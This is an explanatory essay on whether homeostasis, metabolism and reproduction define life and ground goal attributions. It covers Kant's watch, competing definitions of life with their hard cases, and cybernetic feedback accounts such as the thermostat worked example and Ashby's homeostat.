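# Homeostasis, metabolism and reproduction as criteria for life and as grounds for attributing goals, in organisms and in artificial systems

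## The biological criteria for life and the meaning of a goal

Biologists use homeostasis, metabolism and reproduction, among other criteria, to tell living things from non-living ones. An organism keeps its internal conditions within a range (homeostasis), takes in matter and energy and uses them to build, maintain and run its body (metabolism), and produces new individuals of its kind (reproduction). Philosophers have also used these criteria as grounds for saying that a thing has goals. A bacterium swimming toward food seems to have a goal in a way that a stone rolling downhill does not, and one natural explanation is that the bacterium is alive and has to eat. Engineers have built devices that regulate themselves and programs that copy themselves, so the question of which criteria matter for life, and which for having goals, also arises for artificial systems.

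### The textbook list

Biology textbooks usually list the properties of living things instead of defining life. The University of Minnesota's *Definition of Life*, a chapter of an introductory course book, lists eight: order, response to stimuli, reproduction, growth and development, homeostasis, energy processing (another name for metabolism), adaptation, and evolution. BCcampus' *Themes and Concepts of Biology* has almost the same list but reaches nine by counting regulation and homeostasis separately. Treating adaptation as a result of evolution would reduce the first list to seven. The exact number matters little. Order here means organisation into one or more cells. Growth is an increase in size and mass, while development is a change of structure, as when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.

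The University of Minnesota chapter presents the list as a checklist. A non-living thing may have one or two of the properties, but only living things have all of them working together as an integrated system. The checklist depends heavily on this last condition, because most of the properties occur singly in things that nobody thinks are alive. It still has awkward cases, such as the sterile mule and the virus, which copies itself only inside a host cell.

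### How four of the criteria work

The idea of homeostasis goes back to Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist, who held that a stable internal environment is the condition for a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that for Bernard the stability comes first and makes the independence possible. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later coined the word "homeostasis". He chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because temperature, acidity and other internal conditions vary within limits in a healthy body.

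Bodies usually achieve this by negative feedback, in which a change in a quantity triggers a response that pushes the quantity back. (Positive feedback amplifies a change, as the hormone oxytocin does during birth.) *Glycemia Regulation* (Bich, Mossio and Soto, 2020) describes the five components that physiology teachers now treat as standard. Something fixes a normal range, or "set point", for the quantity. A sensor measures the actual value, a detector compares it with the range, a controller turns the difference into a signal, and an effector responds to the signal by shifting the quantity.

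Blood glucose is the worked example. After a meal, glucose from the gut enters the blood, especially the vein that supplies the liver. Beta-cells in the pancreas respond by releasing more insulin. Insulin lowers blood glucose by helping it pass into muscle and fat, promoting its storage as glycogen (a chain of linked glucose units) there and in the liver, and suppressing a second hormone, glucagon. During a fast, the beta-cells release insulin more slowly, which allows the neighbouring alpha-cells to release more glucagon. Glucagon causes the liver to break down its glycogen and make new glucose from amino acids and fats. Both hormones are always in the blood, and the pancreas varies the rate at which it releases them.

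The engineering diagram fits the body only loosely, though. The pancreas is both sensor and controller, with some help from the hypothalamus, a region of the brain. Physiologists infer that the detector is also in the pancreas, but they haven't clearly located it. According to Bich and colleagues, it is unclear what process sets the normal range in an organism, or whether any particular component stores it. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* questions whether glucose has a set point at all. It therefore seems safer to define homeostasis as a quantity staying within a range despite disturbance than to define it by a target stored inside the system.

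Metabolism consists of catabolism, in which a cell breaks molecules down and releases energy, and anabolism, in which it uses energy to build molecules and structures. A small molecule called adenosine triphosphate (ATP) connects the two. As a cell breaks down glucose, it uses part of the energy to attach a third phosphate group to adenosine diphosphate (ADP), making ATP. Elsewhere in the cell, a protein removes that phosphate and couples the removal to a process that would not run by itself. For example, the sodium-potassium pump in animal cell membranes takes the phosphate from one molecule of ATP, changes shape, and moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in, each against the direction in which it would drift. Building proteins also requires ATP, which the cell uses to load each amino acid onto the carrier that brings it to the growing chain.

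Biochemists call ATP an energy currency because the same molecule powers all this work, whatever food the energy came from. A hard-working muscle holds only enough ATP for a few seconds and has to keep remaking it, which is one reason an organism cannot stop metabolising for long without dying or going dormant. Metabolism in this sense involves building the body as well as using energy. An animal turns a good part of its food into its own tissue, whereas a car engine releases energy from petrol without turning any of it into engine parts.

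The bacterium *Escherichia coli* provides a well-understood example of response to stimuli: it moves toward some chemicals and away from others, which is called chemotaxis. The cell swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When receptors on its surface bind more of an attractant, such as an amino acid, they weaken the chemical signals that trigger tumbling, so runs in a good direction last longer. The receptors also adjust to the current concentration over some seconds. In effect, the cell compares the present with the recent past, and it drifts toward the source without any map of where the source is. Biologists use "response to stimuli" to mean a response that works through the organism's own machinery and tends to keep it where it can live, which excludes purely physical changes such as ice melting in warmth.

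Reproduction is simplest in the same bacterium. The two strands of its DNA separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner strand. The two copies then move apart, and the cell builds a wall across its middle and divides in two. Replication means copying in general, and here it covers only the DNA step. The division counts as reproduction because each daughter cell is a new individual of the same kind, which also receives a membrane, the equipment for making proteins, and a running metabolism. Daughters resemble their parent because they inherit its genes, and they differ slightly where there were copying errors.

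### Individuals, life cycles and populations

Some criteria for life apply to a single organism over a short period, while others apply to a whole life cycle. An observer could in principle establish order, metabolism, homeostasis and responsiveness in one afternoon, although homeostasis takes a little time because the observer must see the organism recover from a disturbance. Growth, development and reproduction are different. A newborn kitten does not reproduce and an adult cat has stopped growing, but both are alive, so these criteria must mean that organisms of this kind grow, develop and reproduce at some stage.

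Only populations evolve. Macmillan's biology textbook defines evolution as change in the genetic characteristics of a population over time, which no individual can undergo. English peppered moths became darker during the Industrial Revolution because dark moths were harder to see against the soot and, over the generations, made up more of the population. No individual moth changed colour. Dark wings are a feature of an individual moth, but they count as an adaptation because of what happened to its ancestors.

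A bacterium that swims toward oxygen is doing so now, whatever its ancestors did or its descendants will do. Someone who grounds its goal in metabolism or homeostasis can point to processes in the same cell at the same time, while someone who grounds it in evolution must explain why events long past, in other cells, determine what this one is aiming at.

### Goals, functions and teleonomy

A goal, as used here, is a state that a whole system's behaviour is directed at. A function is what a part or trait is for. Both fall under teleology (from the Greek *telos*, "end"), which means both explanation by ends and the property of being directed at an end. Tugby, in *Teleology*, points out that such explanations need not involve the future causing the present, which is an old objection to them. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the function cannot depend on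 a later event. Goals don't depend on later events either, since a salmon may head for a stream that has dried up.

Goal and function often coincide. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance. However, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything. The goal and function of a single behaviour can also differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check by moving an artificial lamp. He thought the function was to keep the supply of oxygen steady. Okasha says the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that it differs from the goal. The plankton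 track light, although selection favoured the behaviour because of something that usually goes along with light.

Philosophers disagree about whether functions presuppose goals. Tugby favours a theory on which they do, because a part has a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. Many philosophers of biology prefer a theory that identifies a trait's function with the effect that selection retained it for, which makes no reference to goals.

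Biologists of the mid-twentieth century wanted a respectable way to talk about goals in organisms. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word teleonomy for the evolved, end-directed character of organisms, to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. A salmon's journey home can have a goal even if the process that produced salmon had none. Later writers adopted the word without agreeing on its definition. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the most explicit one, in which an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where the process stops. Mayr took the program to be chiefly instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. Because the program exists before the process starts, the endpoint does not have to cause the events that lead to it.

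The weak point in Mayr's view is its reliance on a program. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed in Mayr's sense but hardly looks goal-directed. Okasha thinks the idea of the genome as a program is at best a metaphor, because which genes are active depends so heavily on conditions outside them. He suggests that something of Mayr's view might survive if goal-directed processes share an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. But he doubts that such states can be found in every case, and gives the growth of a tadpole into a frog as a hard one.

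Researchers on animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour caused by something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying toward a light has a goal in Mayr's sense but not in this narrower one. Okasha describes a test proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and the reward is then made unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is habit. Dickinson argued that rats can pass this test by stopping. Bacteria and most machines are not candidates for goals in the narrow sense, so the dispute over whether goals require life mostly concerns the wider sense.

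### Kant's watch

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), the philosopher Immanuel Kant drew a distinction that is still central to much of that dispute. Some things serve an end only in relation to something else. Sandy soil is good for pine trees, but that gives no reason to think that the sea laid down the sand for the pines. A watch is a harder case, because its parts are there for the sake of the whole. But one wheel does not produce the others, and a watch does not replace missing parts, repair itself or make more watches. The cause of its form lies outside it, in a maker who had an idea of the whole.

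Kant gives three respects in which a tree, unlike a watch, is "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind. It produces itself as an individual by turning raw material from outside into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree makes the leaves, for example, but repeatedly stripping them kills the tree. Both the watch and the tree meet the requirement that the parts make sense by reference to the whole, but only the tree meets the further requirement that the parts produce one another.

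Philosophers now say that the watch has extrinsic purposiveness, because it serves the end of a designer or user, while the tree has intrinsic purposiveness, an end of its own. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, consider this distinction Kant's most original contribution to biology, although Kant himself treated purpose in nature as only a way of judging organisms. Bich and colleagues apply much the same contrast to homeostasis, arguing that a steady value in a machine is a goal that an external designer has set, while in an organism it is a means to staying alive.

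Kant's three respects are reproduction, growth through metabolism, and a mutual upkeep of parts that looks something like homeostasis, so they closely match the textbook list. That is probably why the criteria for life came to seem like grounds for attributing goals. But the watch differs from the tree both in having a designer and in not making its own parts, and these two features don't always occur together. A bacterium whose genes an engineer has rewritten to produce a drug serves somebody else's purpose, but it still makes its own parts.

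### Three questions that run together

Whether a thing is alive, whether it has goals, and whether it is useful to describe it as having goals are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others without a further premise. A seed can lie dormant for decades and still be alive, but it is not obvious that it is pursuing a goal during that time. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room and nobody thinks it is alive, so if it has a goal, having a goal does not require life. Okasha observes that evolutionary biologists explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. This description can be useful even if no rat has ever had such a thought, because it can lead a biologist to the right account of why the behaviour evolved.

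Much of the disagreement about machines comes from confusing these with one another. Someone who concludes that a program lacks goals because it is not alive is assuming that goals require life. To conclude that it has goals because talk of goals predicts its behaviour, one must assume that having a goal involves nothing more than being predictable in this way. The right assumption depends on what grounds a goal, and there are five main views on that.

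- Feedback control is enough: a system has a goal if it corrects its own departures from some state, whatever it is made of.
- Goals come from metabolic need, so that only a being that must keep taking in matter and energy in order to go on existing has anything to aim at.
- A system has goals of its own when its parts produce and maintain one another, and its basic goal is the continuation of that organisation.
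- History decides the matter, and the goal of a behaviour is the effect for which selection retained behaviour of that kind in the past.
- To have a goal is simply to behave in a way that people can explain and predict best by attributing that goal.

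## Whether the criteria define life

Anyone who holds that only living things have goals needs an account of what life is, and biologists have not agreed on one. There may be thousands of competing definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*. Philosophers usually want a definition to give conditions that every living thing meets and nothing else does, so one good counterexample refutes it. Working scientists often want something looser, such as a rule for what to look for on Mars. Some of the disagreement comes from judging these working rules by the philosophers' standard.

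### Four ways of defining life

The best-known definition, which comes from NASA's search for life on other planets, describes life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". The biochemist Gerald Joyce published it in 1994. As Joyce explains in *The RNA World*, Darwinian evolution is a repeating cycle of three processes. Amplification copies an organism's genetic description, mutation makes the copies differ, and selection determines which variants go on to the next round. *Q&A*, an explainer on synthetic biology, reports that by "self-sustained" the panel behind the definition meant only that no gardener or keeper has to provide for the system, so a living thing can still need food. The word "chemical" rules out anything that exists purely as a program.

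*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2013) goes through the seven "pillars" of life that the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed in 2002. A living thing has a program, an organised plan of its ingredients and how they interact. It can change that program (improvisation), which organisms do through mutation and selection. It has a boundary (compartmentalisation), takes in energy, and makes up for its own wear and tear (regeneration). It responds to hazards (adaptability) and keeps its chemical reactions from interfering with one another (seclusion). Reproduction counts only as one way of regenerating, alongside self-repair, and is not a separate pillar.

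The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who worked on the problem from the early 1970s, divided the criteria into two groups. Every living individual must meet the "real" criteria throughout its life: it forms a single unit, metabolises, stays stable while its surroundings change, has a part that carries information about the whole, and regulates its own processes. The "potential" criteria are growth and reproduction, the capacity for hereditary change, and mortality. An individual can lack these and still be alive, but a living world could not last and evolve if every individual lacked them.

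Gánti also designed the chemoton, the simplest chemical system that he thought would be alive. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man‐made life*, describe its three subsystems, which are a metabolism, an inheritance system and a membrane. The three depend on one another chemically. The metabolic subsystem is a cycle of reactions that turns nutrients into more of the cycle's own ingredients and into raw material for the other two. The inheritance subsystem is a chain molecule that serves as a template for copies of itself. The copying releases a by-product that the membrane's building blocks require, so the membrane can grow only as the template multiplies. Eventually the membrane has too much surface for the volume inside it, and the chemoton splits in two. Peng and colleagues judged in 2023 that chemists had made substantial progress on metabolism,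 inheritance and membranes but had not yet made a living thing from non-living components.

Some definitions of life require only self-maintenance. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi defines a living system as one with a semi-permeable boundary that sustains itself through its own internal processes, using nutrients and energy from outside. The theory of autopoiesis similarly defines a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. Neither definition requires the system to have descendants. In *Defining Life*, a review of a journal issue on the subject, Gayon (2010) describes the standard view as combining two criteria, that individuals maintain themselves and that populations of them evolve without a fixed limit.

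### The hard cases

Taken literally, these definitions give the following verdicts on six awkward cases.

| Case | NASA | Koshland | Gánti's real criteria | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Out: inherits nothing | Out: no program | Out: carries no information | Out: builds no boundary |
| Crystal | Out: grows but does not evolve | Out: no energy intake | Out: no metabolism | Out: does not rebuild itself |
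| Mule | Out, if the test is for individuals | Nearly in: repairs itself, but has no descendants to carry a changed program | In | In |
| Dormant spore | In: can still germinate and multiply | Unclear: has a program and a boundary but uses hardly any energy | Out until it germinates | Out until it germinates |
| Virus | Disputed: evolves but needs a host | Out: no energy supply of its own | Out: no metabolism | Out: the host makes its parts |
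| Prion | Disputed: evolves a little but needs a host | Out: no compartment | Out: no metabolism | Out: the host makes the protein |

Flames and crystals are a problem mainly for definitions with a single condition. Cleland and Chyba (2002) note in *Defining 'Life'* that metabolic definitions have difficulty excluding fire, and thermodynamic ones crystals. A flame takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste, and produces the heat that keeps it burning. But it does not build a body out of what it takes in, so it has no metabolism in the sense biologists need.

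Viruses divide biologists much more. In an informal poll mentioned in Abbott and Persson's *The problem of defining life*, 40 biologists at Lund University split almost exactly in half over whether viruses are alive. Koh and Ling cite a microbiology course in which 79% of the students changed their answer during a debate. Dependence on a host does not obviously rule out being alive, because biologists count the bacterium *Rickettsia* as alive even though it can live only inside other cells. Unlike viruses, however, *Rickettsia* has its own metabolism. The biologist Patrick Forterre has argued that an infected cell becomes a viral organism, in which case the particle usually called a virus is only one stage of something living.

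A prion is even simpler. It is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same type take on its shape, so it spreads without any genes. Prions are a problem for evolutionary definitions of life because they come in variants that can compete.

Gayon recounts that eighteenth-century naturalists argued over whether a dried spore had "latent life" or came back from the dead. Most people would now call the spore alive. But if its metabolism has stopped altogether, it does not meet Gánti's real criteria, and we need a third status between living and dead for things that are not living now but could be. *Reflections upon a new definition of life* (2023) adopts such a status, treating dormant seeds, ultracold cells and viruses as living systems that are temporarily lifeless.

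### Why reproduction fails as a test of an individual

Koshland told a story about a meeting at which scientists had nearly agreed that the ability to reproduce was the essential characteristic of life. Someone then pointed out that, by that standard, one rabbit would be dead, while a male and a female together would be alive. Requiring only that organisms of the kind reproduce at some stage would count lone rabbits as alive, as it did kittens, but not mules, which are the offspring of a horse and a donkey and, with very rare exceptions, never have young.

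Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends the NASA definition by denying that the mule refutes it, and connects the issue with the idea of life as a collective phenomenon. *The essence of life* goes further and calls the definition itself defective, because only lineages evolve and a fertile rabbit therefore fails the test just as the mule does. The paper proposes splitting the definition into one part for forms of life and another for living individuals. Cleland and Chyba had warned that a division between "life" and "living entities" could be an ad hoc way to protect a favoured definition. That seems a little harsh, because the fact that individuals do not evolve is an independent reason for the division. But once the evolutionary condition applies only to lineages, it can no longer settle whether a particular animal is alive.

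Gánti's distinction deals with the same problem more neatly. Reproduction is only a potential criterion because an animal does not become less alive when it is sterilised or grows too old to breed, whereas it dies within minutes or days if its metabolism stops and it cannot go dormant. Reproduction still matters for explaining why organisms exist at all, but even there it need not involve the exact copying of genes. Cleland and Chyba describe the physicist Freeman Dyson's hypothesis that early cells metabolised and divided before they could replicate accurately. Such cells would not yet have been undergoing Darwinian evolution, but it would be odd to insist that they were not alive.

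### What surveys of definitions have found

Some researchers have looked for a common core in the definitions of life that scientists have published. In 2011 Edward Trifonov sorted the vocabulary of 123 definitions into nine groups of related words, including energy, matter, environment, reproduction and evolution. He judged that reproduction and evolution were the smallest set that could stand in for the rest, which gave him the definition "self-reproduction with variations".

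This method can mislead, because a word can be common in definitions without naming anything essential. Trifonov's formula again excludes the mule. It may also include too much. Kee and McCrum (2026), in *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature*, claim that it fits Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. Their evidence is that random starting patterns keep changing for far longer under Conway's rules than under 1,000 other sets of rules. That result is striking, but it doesn't show that the patterns reproduce.

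Christophe Malaterre and Jean-François Chartier instead studied how biologists write about particular entities. In 2019 they applied topic modelling, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, to some 30,000 scientific articles, and examined which topics were associated with bacteria, viruses, prions and a few others. They found eight clusters of properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists alongside Trifonov's groups. Two clusters concern metabolism and protein synthesis, three cover cell structure, evolvability and genetics respectively, and three concern interactions with the environment. Viruses came out as less alive than bacteria, and Malaterre and Chartier concluded that being alive is a matter of degree. One of the environmental clusters is about human physiology and immune responses, which probably reflects the amount of medical research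 more than the nature of life.

In the most recent survey, *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers from biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences, and analysed 68 answers. Three language models rated every pair of definitions from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). Bender and colleagues averaged 18 ratings for each pair and grouped the definitions that agreed most into eight clusters. Two of the clusters contain 45 of the 68 definitions. Definitions in one describe a living thing as a self-maintaining system that processes information and pursues goals, while those in the other emphasise self-organisation driven by a flow of energy. The groupings are not very firm, because the models were consistent with one another on only slightly more than half of the pairs.

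Bender and colleagues also sorted the answers by hand and found that 54% of the definitions treated life as continuous rather than all-or-nothing. They list 17 respondents under autonomy, agency or goal-directedness, and 14 under replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity. The survey shows that a good number of serious researchers build goals into the definition of life, but it doesn't show what scientists in general think. Bender and colleagues picked the respondents themselves, don't claim that the sample is representative, and contributed two of the definitions. Michael Levin, whose laboratory ran the project, is known for attributing goals to cells and tissues, which may have affected whom they thought to ask.

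### The case against defining life

The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks the search for a definition of life is premature. She and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argue that definitions analyse concepts people already have. This works for "bachelor", because human convention alone decides who is one, but not for a natural kind, a category whose membership depends on nature.

Cleland and Chyba use the example of water before anyone knew about molecules. People could have defined it as the wet, odourless, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst, but another liquid might have had all those properties, and different people would have picked different ones. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, "strong water". Only molecular theory made it possible to say that water is H₂O, which Cleland and Chyba regard as a discovery about water that reflection on the word could not have produced.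 They argue that if life is a natural kind, debating metabolism and reproduction without a general theory of living systems is like debating whether wetness or tastelessness is essential to water. If life is not a natural kind, a definition is only a choice about how to use a word.

In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbial metabolism. One experiment gave a result that, by itself, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life. Another instrument found no organic molecules, and many scientists took that as decisive evidence against life. It later appeared that this instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The first result has other explanations and doesn't show that the soil contained life, but the case suggests that assuming a definition ("no organics, no life") can lead scientists to rule out life too early.

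Cleland proposes instead that scientists use tentative criteria and look for anomalies. Abbott and Persson object that a scientist who has no idea what life is would not know which anomalies to investigate. All known life also has a single origin, so the theory Cleland wants may have to wait for a second example of life, which nobody could recognise without the theory. I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because chemists studied water for centuries before they had a theory of it.

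The philosopher Edouard Machery similarly argues that a single definition of life is either impossible or pointless, depending on whether it aims at the everyday concept or a scientific one. Psychologists have found that people mostly sort things by their resemblance to typical cases or by rough theories, so the everyday concept probably has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions to discover. Astrobiologists, evolutionary biologists and researchers on artificial life define life differently because they need a definition for different purposes, and there is no reason to expect them to converge. In the version of the argument that *Life's mechanism* (2020) reports, a precise scientific definition could never match the lay meaning.

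The everyday half of the dilemma is persuasive. The scientific half depends on a prediction about how the sciences will develop, but sciences sometimes converge, as physics and chemistry did on the nature of water. *Life's mechanism* itself treats the differences between disciplines as a reason to integrate their knowledge rather than give up.

### Clusters, degrees and several concepts of life

One reply to the sceptics is to stop asking for necessary and sufficient conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways, and Abbott and Persson suggest that living things may be like this too. They scored 32 entities, from humans and yeast to snowflakes and prions, on about 30 criteria taken from textbooks and research papers. A cluster analysis separated most of the living things from the non-living. It placed viruses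 among the non-living things, and sperm and red blood cells beside parasitic bacteria.

They also tested which criteria best predicted whether something counts as alive. When they classed the ambiguous cases as non-living, feeding and homeostasis were enough to sort all 32 entities correctly. When they classed the same cases as living, the analysis sorted only 14 correctly. Reproduction was among the poor predictors either way, since viruses and prions also multiply in some sense. These results only suggest that metabolism and homeostasis should rank ahead of reproduction, because Abbott and Persson had to decide beforehand which entities were alive, and they call their results preliminary. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* raises the more general objection that any list of typical properties comes from the one sample of life that we know.

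If resemblance is what matters, life is plausibly a matter of degree. The biochemist Nick Lane, one of Bender and colleagues' respondents, wrote that "drawing a line across a continuum is always arbitrary". This view works well for viruses and for the origin of life, when chemistry presumably became biology by small steps. It works less well for mules, which are no less alive than horses. Researchers also often understand the difference between life and non-life as one of kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

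Another possibility is to use several concepts of life, as biologists already do with species. A mule would then be alive in the metabolic sense but not the evolutionary one, and a virus the reverse. There would be no further question about whether either is "really" alive. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* makes a related proposal, using the new word "lyfe" for a broader category that includes familiar life as a special case. To qualify, a system must dissipate energy, promote its own growth, keep itself stable through homeostasis, and learn. Abbott and Persson object that one shared definition would make it easier for the public and policymakers to discuss new forms of life. That is a fair point about communication, but it gives no reason to think that a single category exists.

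### Resting goals on being alive

It would be strange to deny that a thirsty mule walking to a trough has a goal just because it cannot have foals. Someone who thinks that goals require life therefore can't mean life in the Darwinian sense, at least as a test of individuals. Metabolic or self-maintaining life is a better candidate, since the mule has it and a dormant spore, which isn't doing anything, lacks it until it germinates. But the argument then depends on metabolism or self-maintenance, and calling a thing alive does not explain why rebuilding itself should mean that it is aiming at something.

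Cluster definitions further weaken the inference from life to goals. A thing might count as alive partly because it contains DNA or consists of cells, and neither is obviously connected with having a goal. If life comes in degrees, then either goals do too or they begin at some threshold, which would need its own defence.

Arguing from life to goals also risks circularity. If the definition of life includes goal-directedness, researchers would have to know whether a machine has goals before they could tell whether it is alive, so its being alive could not ground its goals. The argument has to start from a property that can be identified without already knowing about goals. Metabolism, homeostasis and reproduction all qualify, and researchers can test for each even if the sceptics are right that "life" has no definition.

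## The view that feedback control is enough for a goal

Homeostasis is the easiest of the three properties to find in a machine. Self-correcting devices such as thermostats have led some engineers and philosophers to conclude that feedback control is enough for a system to have a goal, even if the system is not alive.

The view is attractive partly because it makes goals less mysterious. A target-seeking device, for example, turns left because it is currently off course. The view also explains why goals seem so common in living things by appealing to the many feedback systems in organisms rather than to life itself.

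### The 1943 classification of behaviour

The classic statement of the view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed to study any object, living or not, by relating its inputs to its outputs and ignoring what is inside it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between a current state and an intended one.

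Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the energy for its flight remains in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the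 paths of both the stone and the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but denied that purpose is just a matter of interpretation. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose of bringing it to the mouth, not the muscle contractions that get it there. They also denied that every machine has a purpose in their sense. A roulette wheel is built to have none. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed at any final condition. A homing torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking the target is part of how it operates. "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in the Kantian tradition, where an intrinsic purpose has to be the thing's own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the cybernetic account inherited its ambiguity on this point from earlier behaviourist psychology.

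Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also classify a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any new signal to correct it. The two claims are compatible only if signals received before the movement starts are enough to meet this requirement. In that case, it is hard to see why a gun that someone has aimed should not count as purposeful too.

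Their best evidence comes from how feedback fails. If a machine that chases a moving light overshoots, it receives a stronger correction in the opposite direction and swings more and more widely until it misses. Something very similar happens when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, lift a glass of water. The hand is steady at rest but swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. This supports the idea that people reach their goals by means of feedback, but it is much weaker support for the claim that anything with feedback has a goal, because nobody doubted that the patients had goals.

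They based the stronger claim on the lack of a relevant difference between organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and machines largely of metal, and the two distribute energy differently, but both show the same broad classes of behaviour. They wrote that no one had yet found a property qualitatively unique to either group. Anyone who grants goals to the amoeba but denies them to the torpedo therefore has to name a property that distinguishes the two and explain why it matters.

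### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and a dead band of 1 °C. It turns the boiler on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when the room warms to 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures it leaves the boiler as it is, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. Suppose also that the room loses 0.1 °C an hour for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and that the boiler adds 4.5 °C an hour when it is running.

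When it is 5 °C outside, the room loses about 1.5 °C an hour and takes 40 minutes to cool through the dead band. The boiler then comes on and warms the room at a net rate of about 3 °C an hour, which takes it back through the band in 20 minutes. The boiler therefore runs for a third of the time. If the temperature outside falls to −10 °C, the room cools in 20 minutes and takes 40 to warm up, so the boiler runs for two-thirds of the time. The heating system has doubled its output and kept the room in the same range, although it has no information about the weather and responds only to the error.

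The correction has limits. This boiler can keep the room at most 45 °C warmer than the outdoors, so when it is −30 °C outside, the boiler runs continuously and the room settles at 15 °C. The system also has no way to cool the room on a hot day.

In the 1943 classification, the whole heating system is active because it burns fuel, purposeful because its behaviour leads to a definite condition, and controlled by feedback. It is not predictive, but it would be if the thermostat learned how long the house takes to warm up and started the boiler early. The set point comes from outside the system. According to *The Things We Do*, a human operator provides the goal, and the control system represents that goal as a signal and compares it with the measured value.

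### Ashby's homeostat

An engineer has also decided in advance that the thermostat will respond to a cold room by turning on the gas. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know how a machine could find a suitable response for itself. He started from what he called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for an animal to survive. He considered behaviour adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. To demonstrate the idea, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat, which Asaro dates to 1947 in *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

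The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet that could swing on a pivot. The magnet's angle represented an essential variable, and the middle of its range represented safe values. Each magnet's position controlled an electric current that its unit sent to the other three and back to itself. The four currents a unit received together determined which way its magnet turned, so a disturbance to any unit spread to the others and then back to that unit.

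The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets settled in the middle or ran off to the side. If a magnet went outside its limits, a relay turned a rotary switch in that unit to a new position, which changed some of the unit's connections to settings Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving to a new position at short intervals until the magnet was back within its limits. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together allowed 390,625 combinations.

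The machine therefore had two kinds of feedback, one inside the other. When Ashby gave a magnet a small push, the currents returned it to the middle without any switch moving. When he reversed one of the connections by hand, the currents began to amplify disturbances instead of correcting them. The magnets drifted past their limits, the switches turned, and after some trials the machine reached a combination that compensated for the reversal. It also recovered after he joined two magnets so that they had to move together, although he had not designed a response to either change.

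The homeostat is a counterexample to the complaint that a feedback device only makes corrections that somebody has built into it, because it finds its corrections by random search. Ashby recognised that this is a slow way to adapt, since a random search takes impossibly long when many parts have to be right at once. The basic machine also kept no record of settings that had worked before. Some recent learning programs improve on it by treating the return of an internal variable toward its set point as a reward. But Ashby still chose the limits within which the homeostat kept its magnets, and nothing about the machine made it better for them to be near the middle.

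### Nagel's three conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to say more exactly which systems are goal-directed. According to Okasha, Nagel's example was the regulation of water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. Such a system has plasticity, meaning it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. It also has persistence, meaning it stays on course despite disturbances because changes in some parts compensate for changes in others. The kidneys excrete more water when someone drinks a lot and less when the person sweats.

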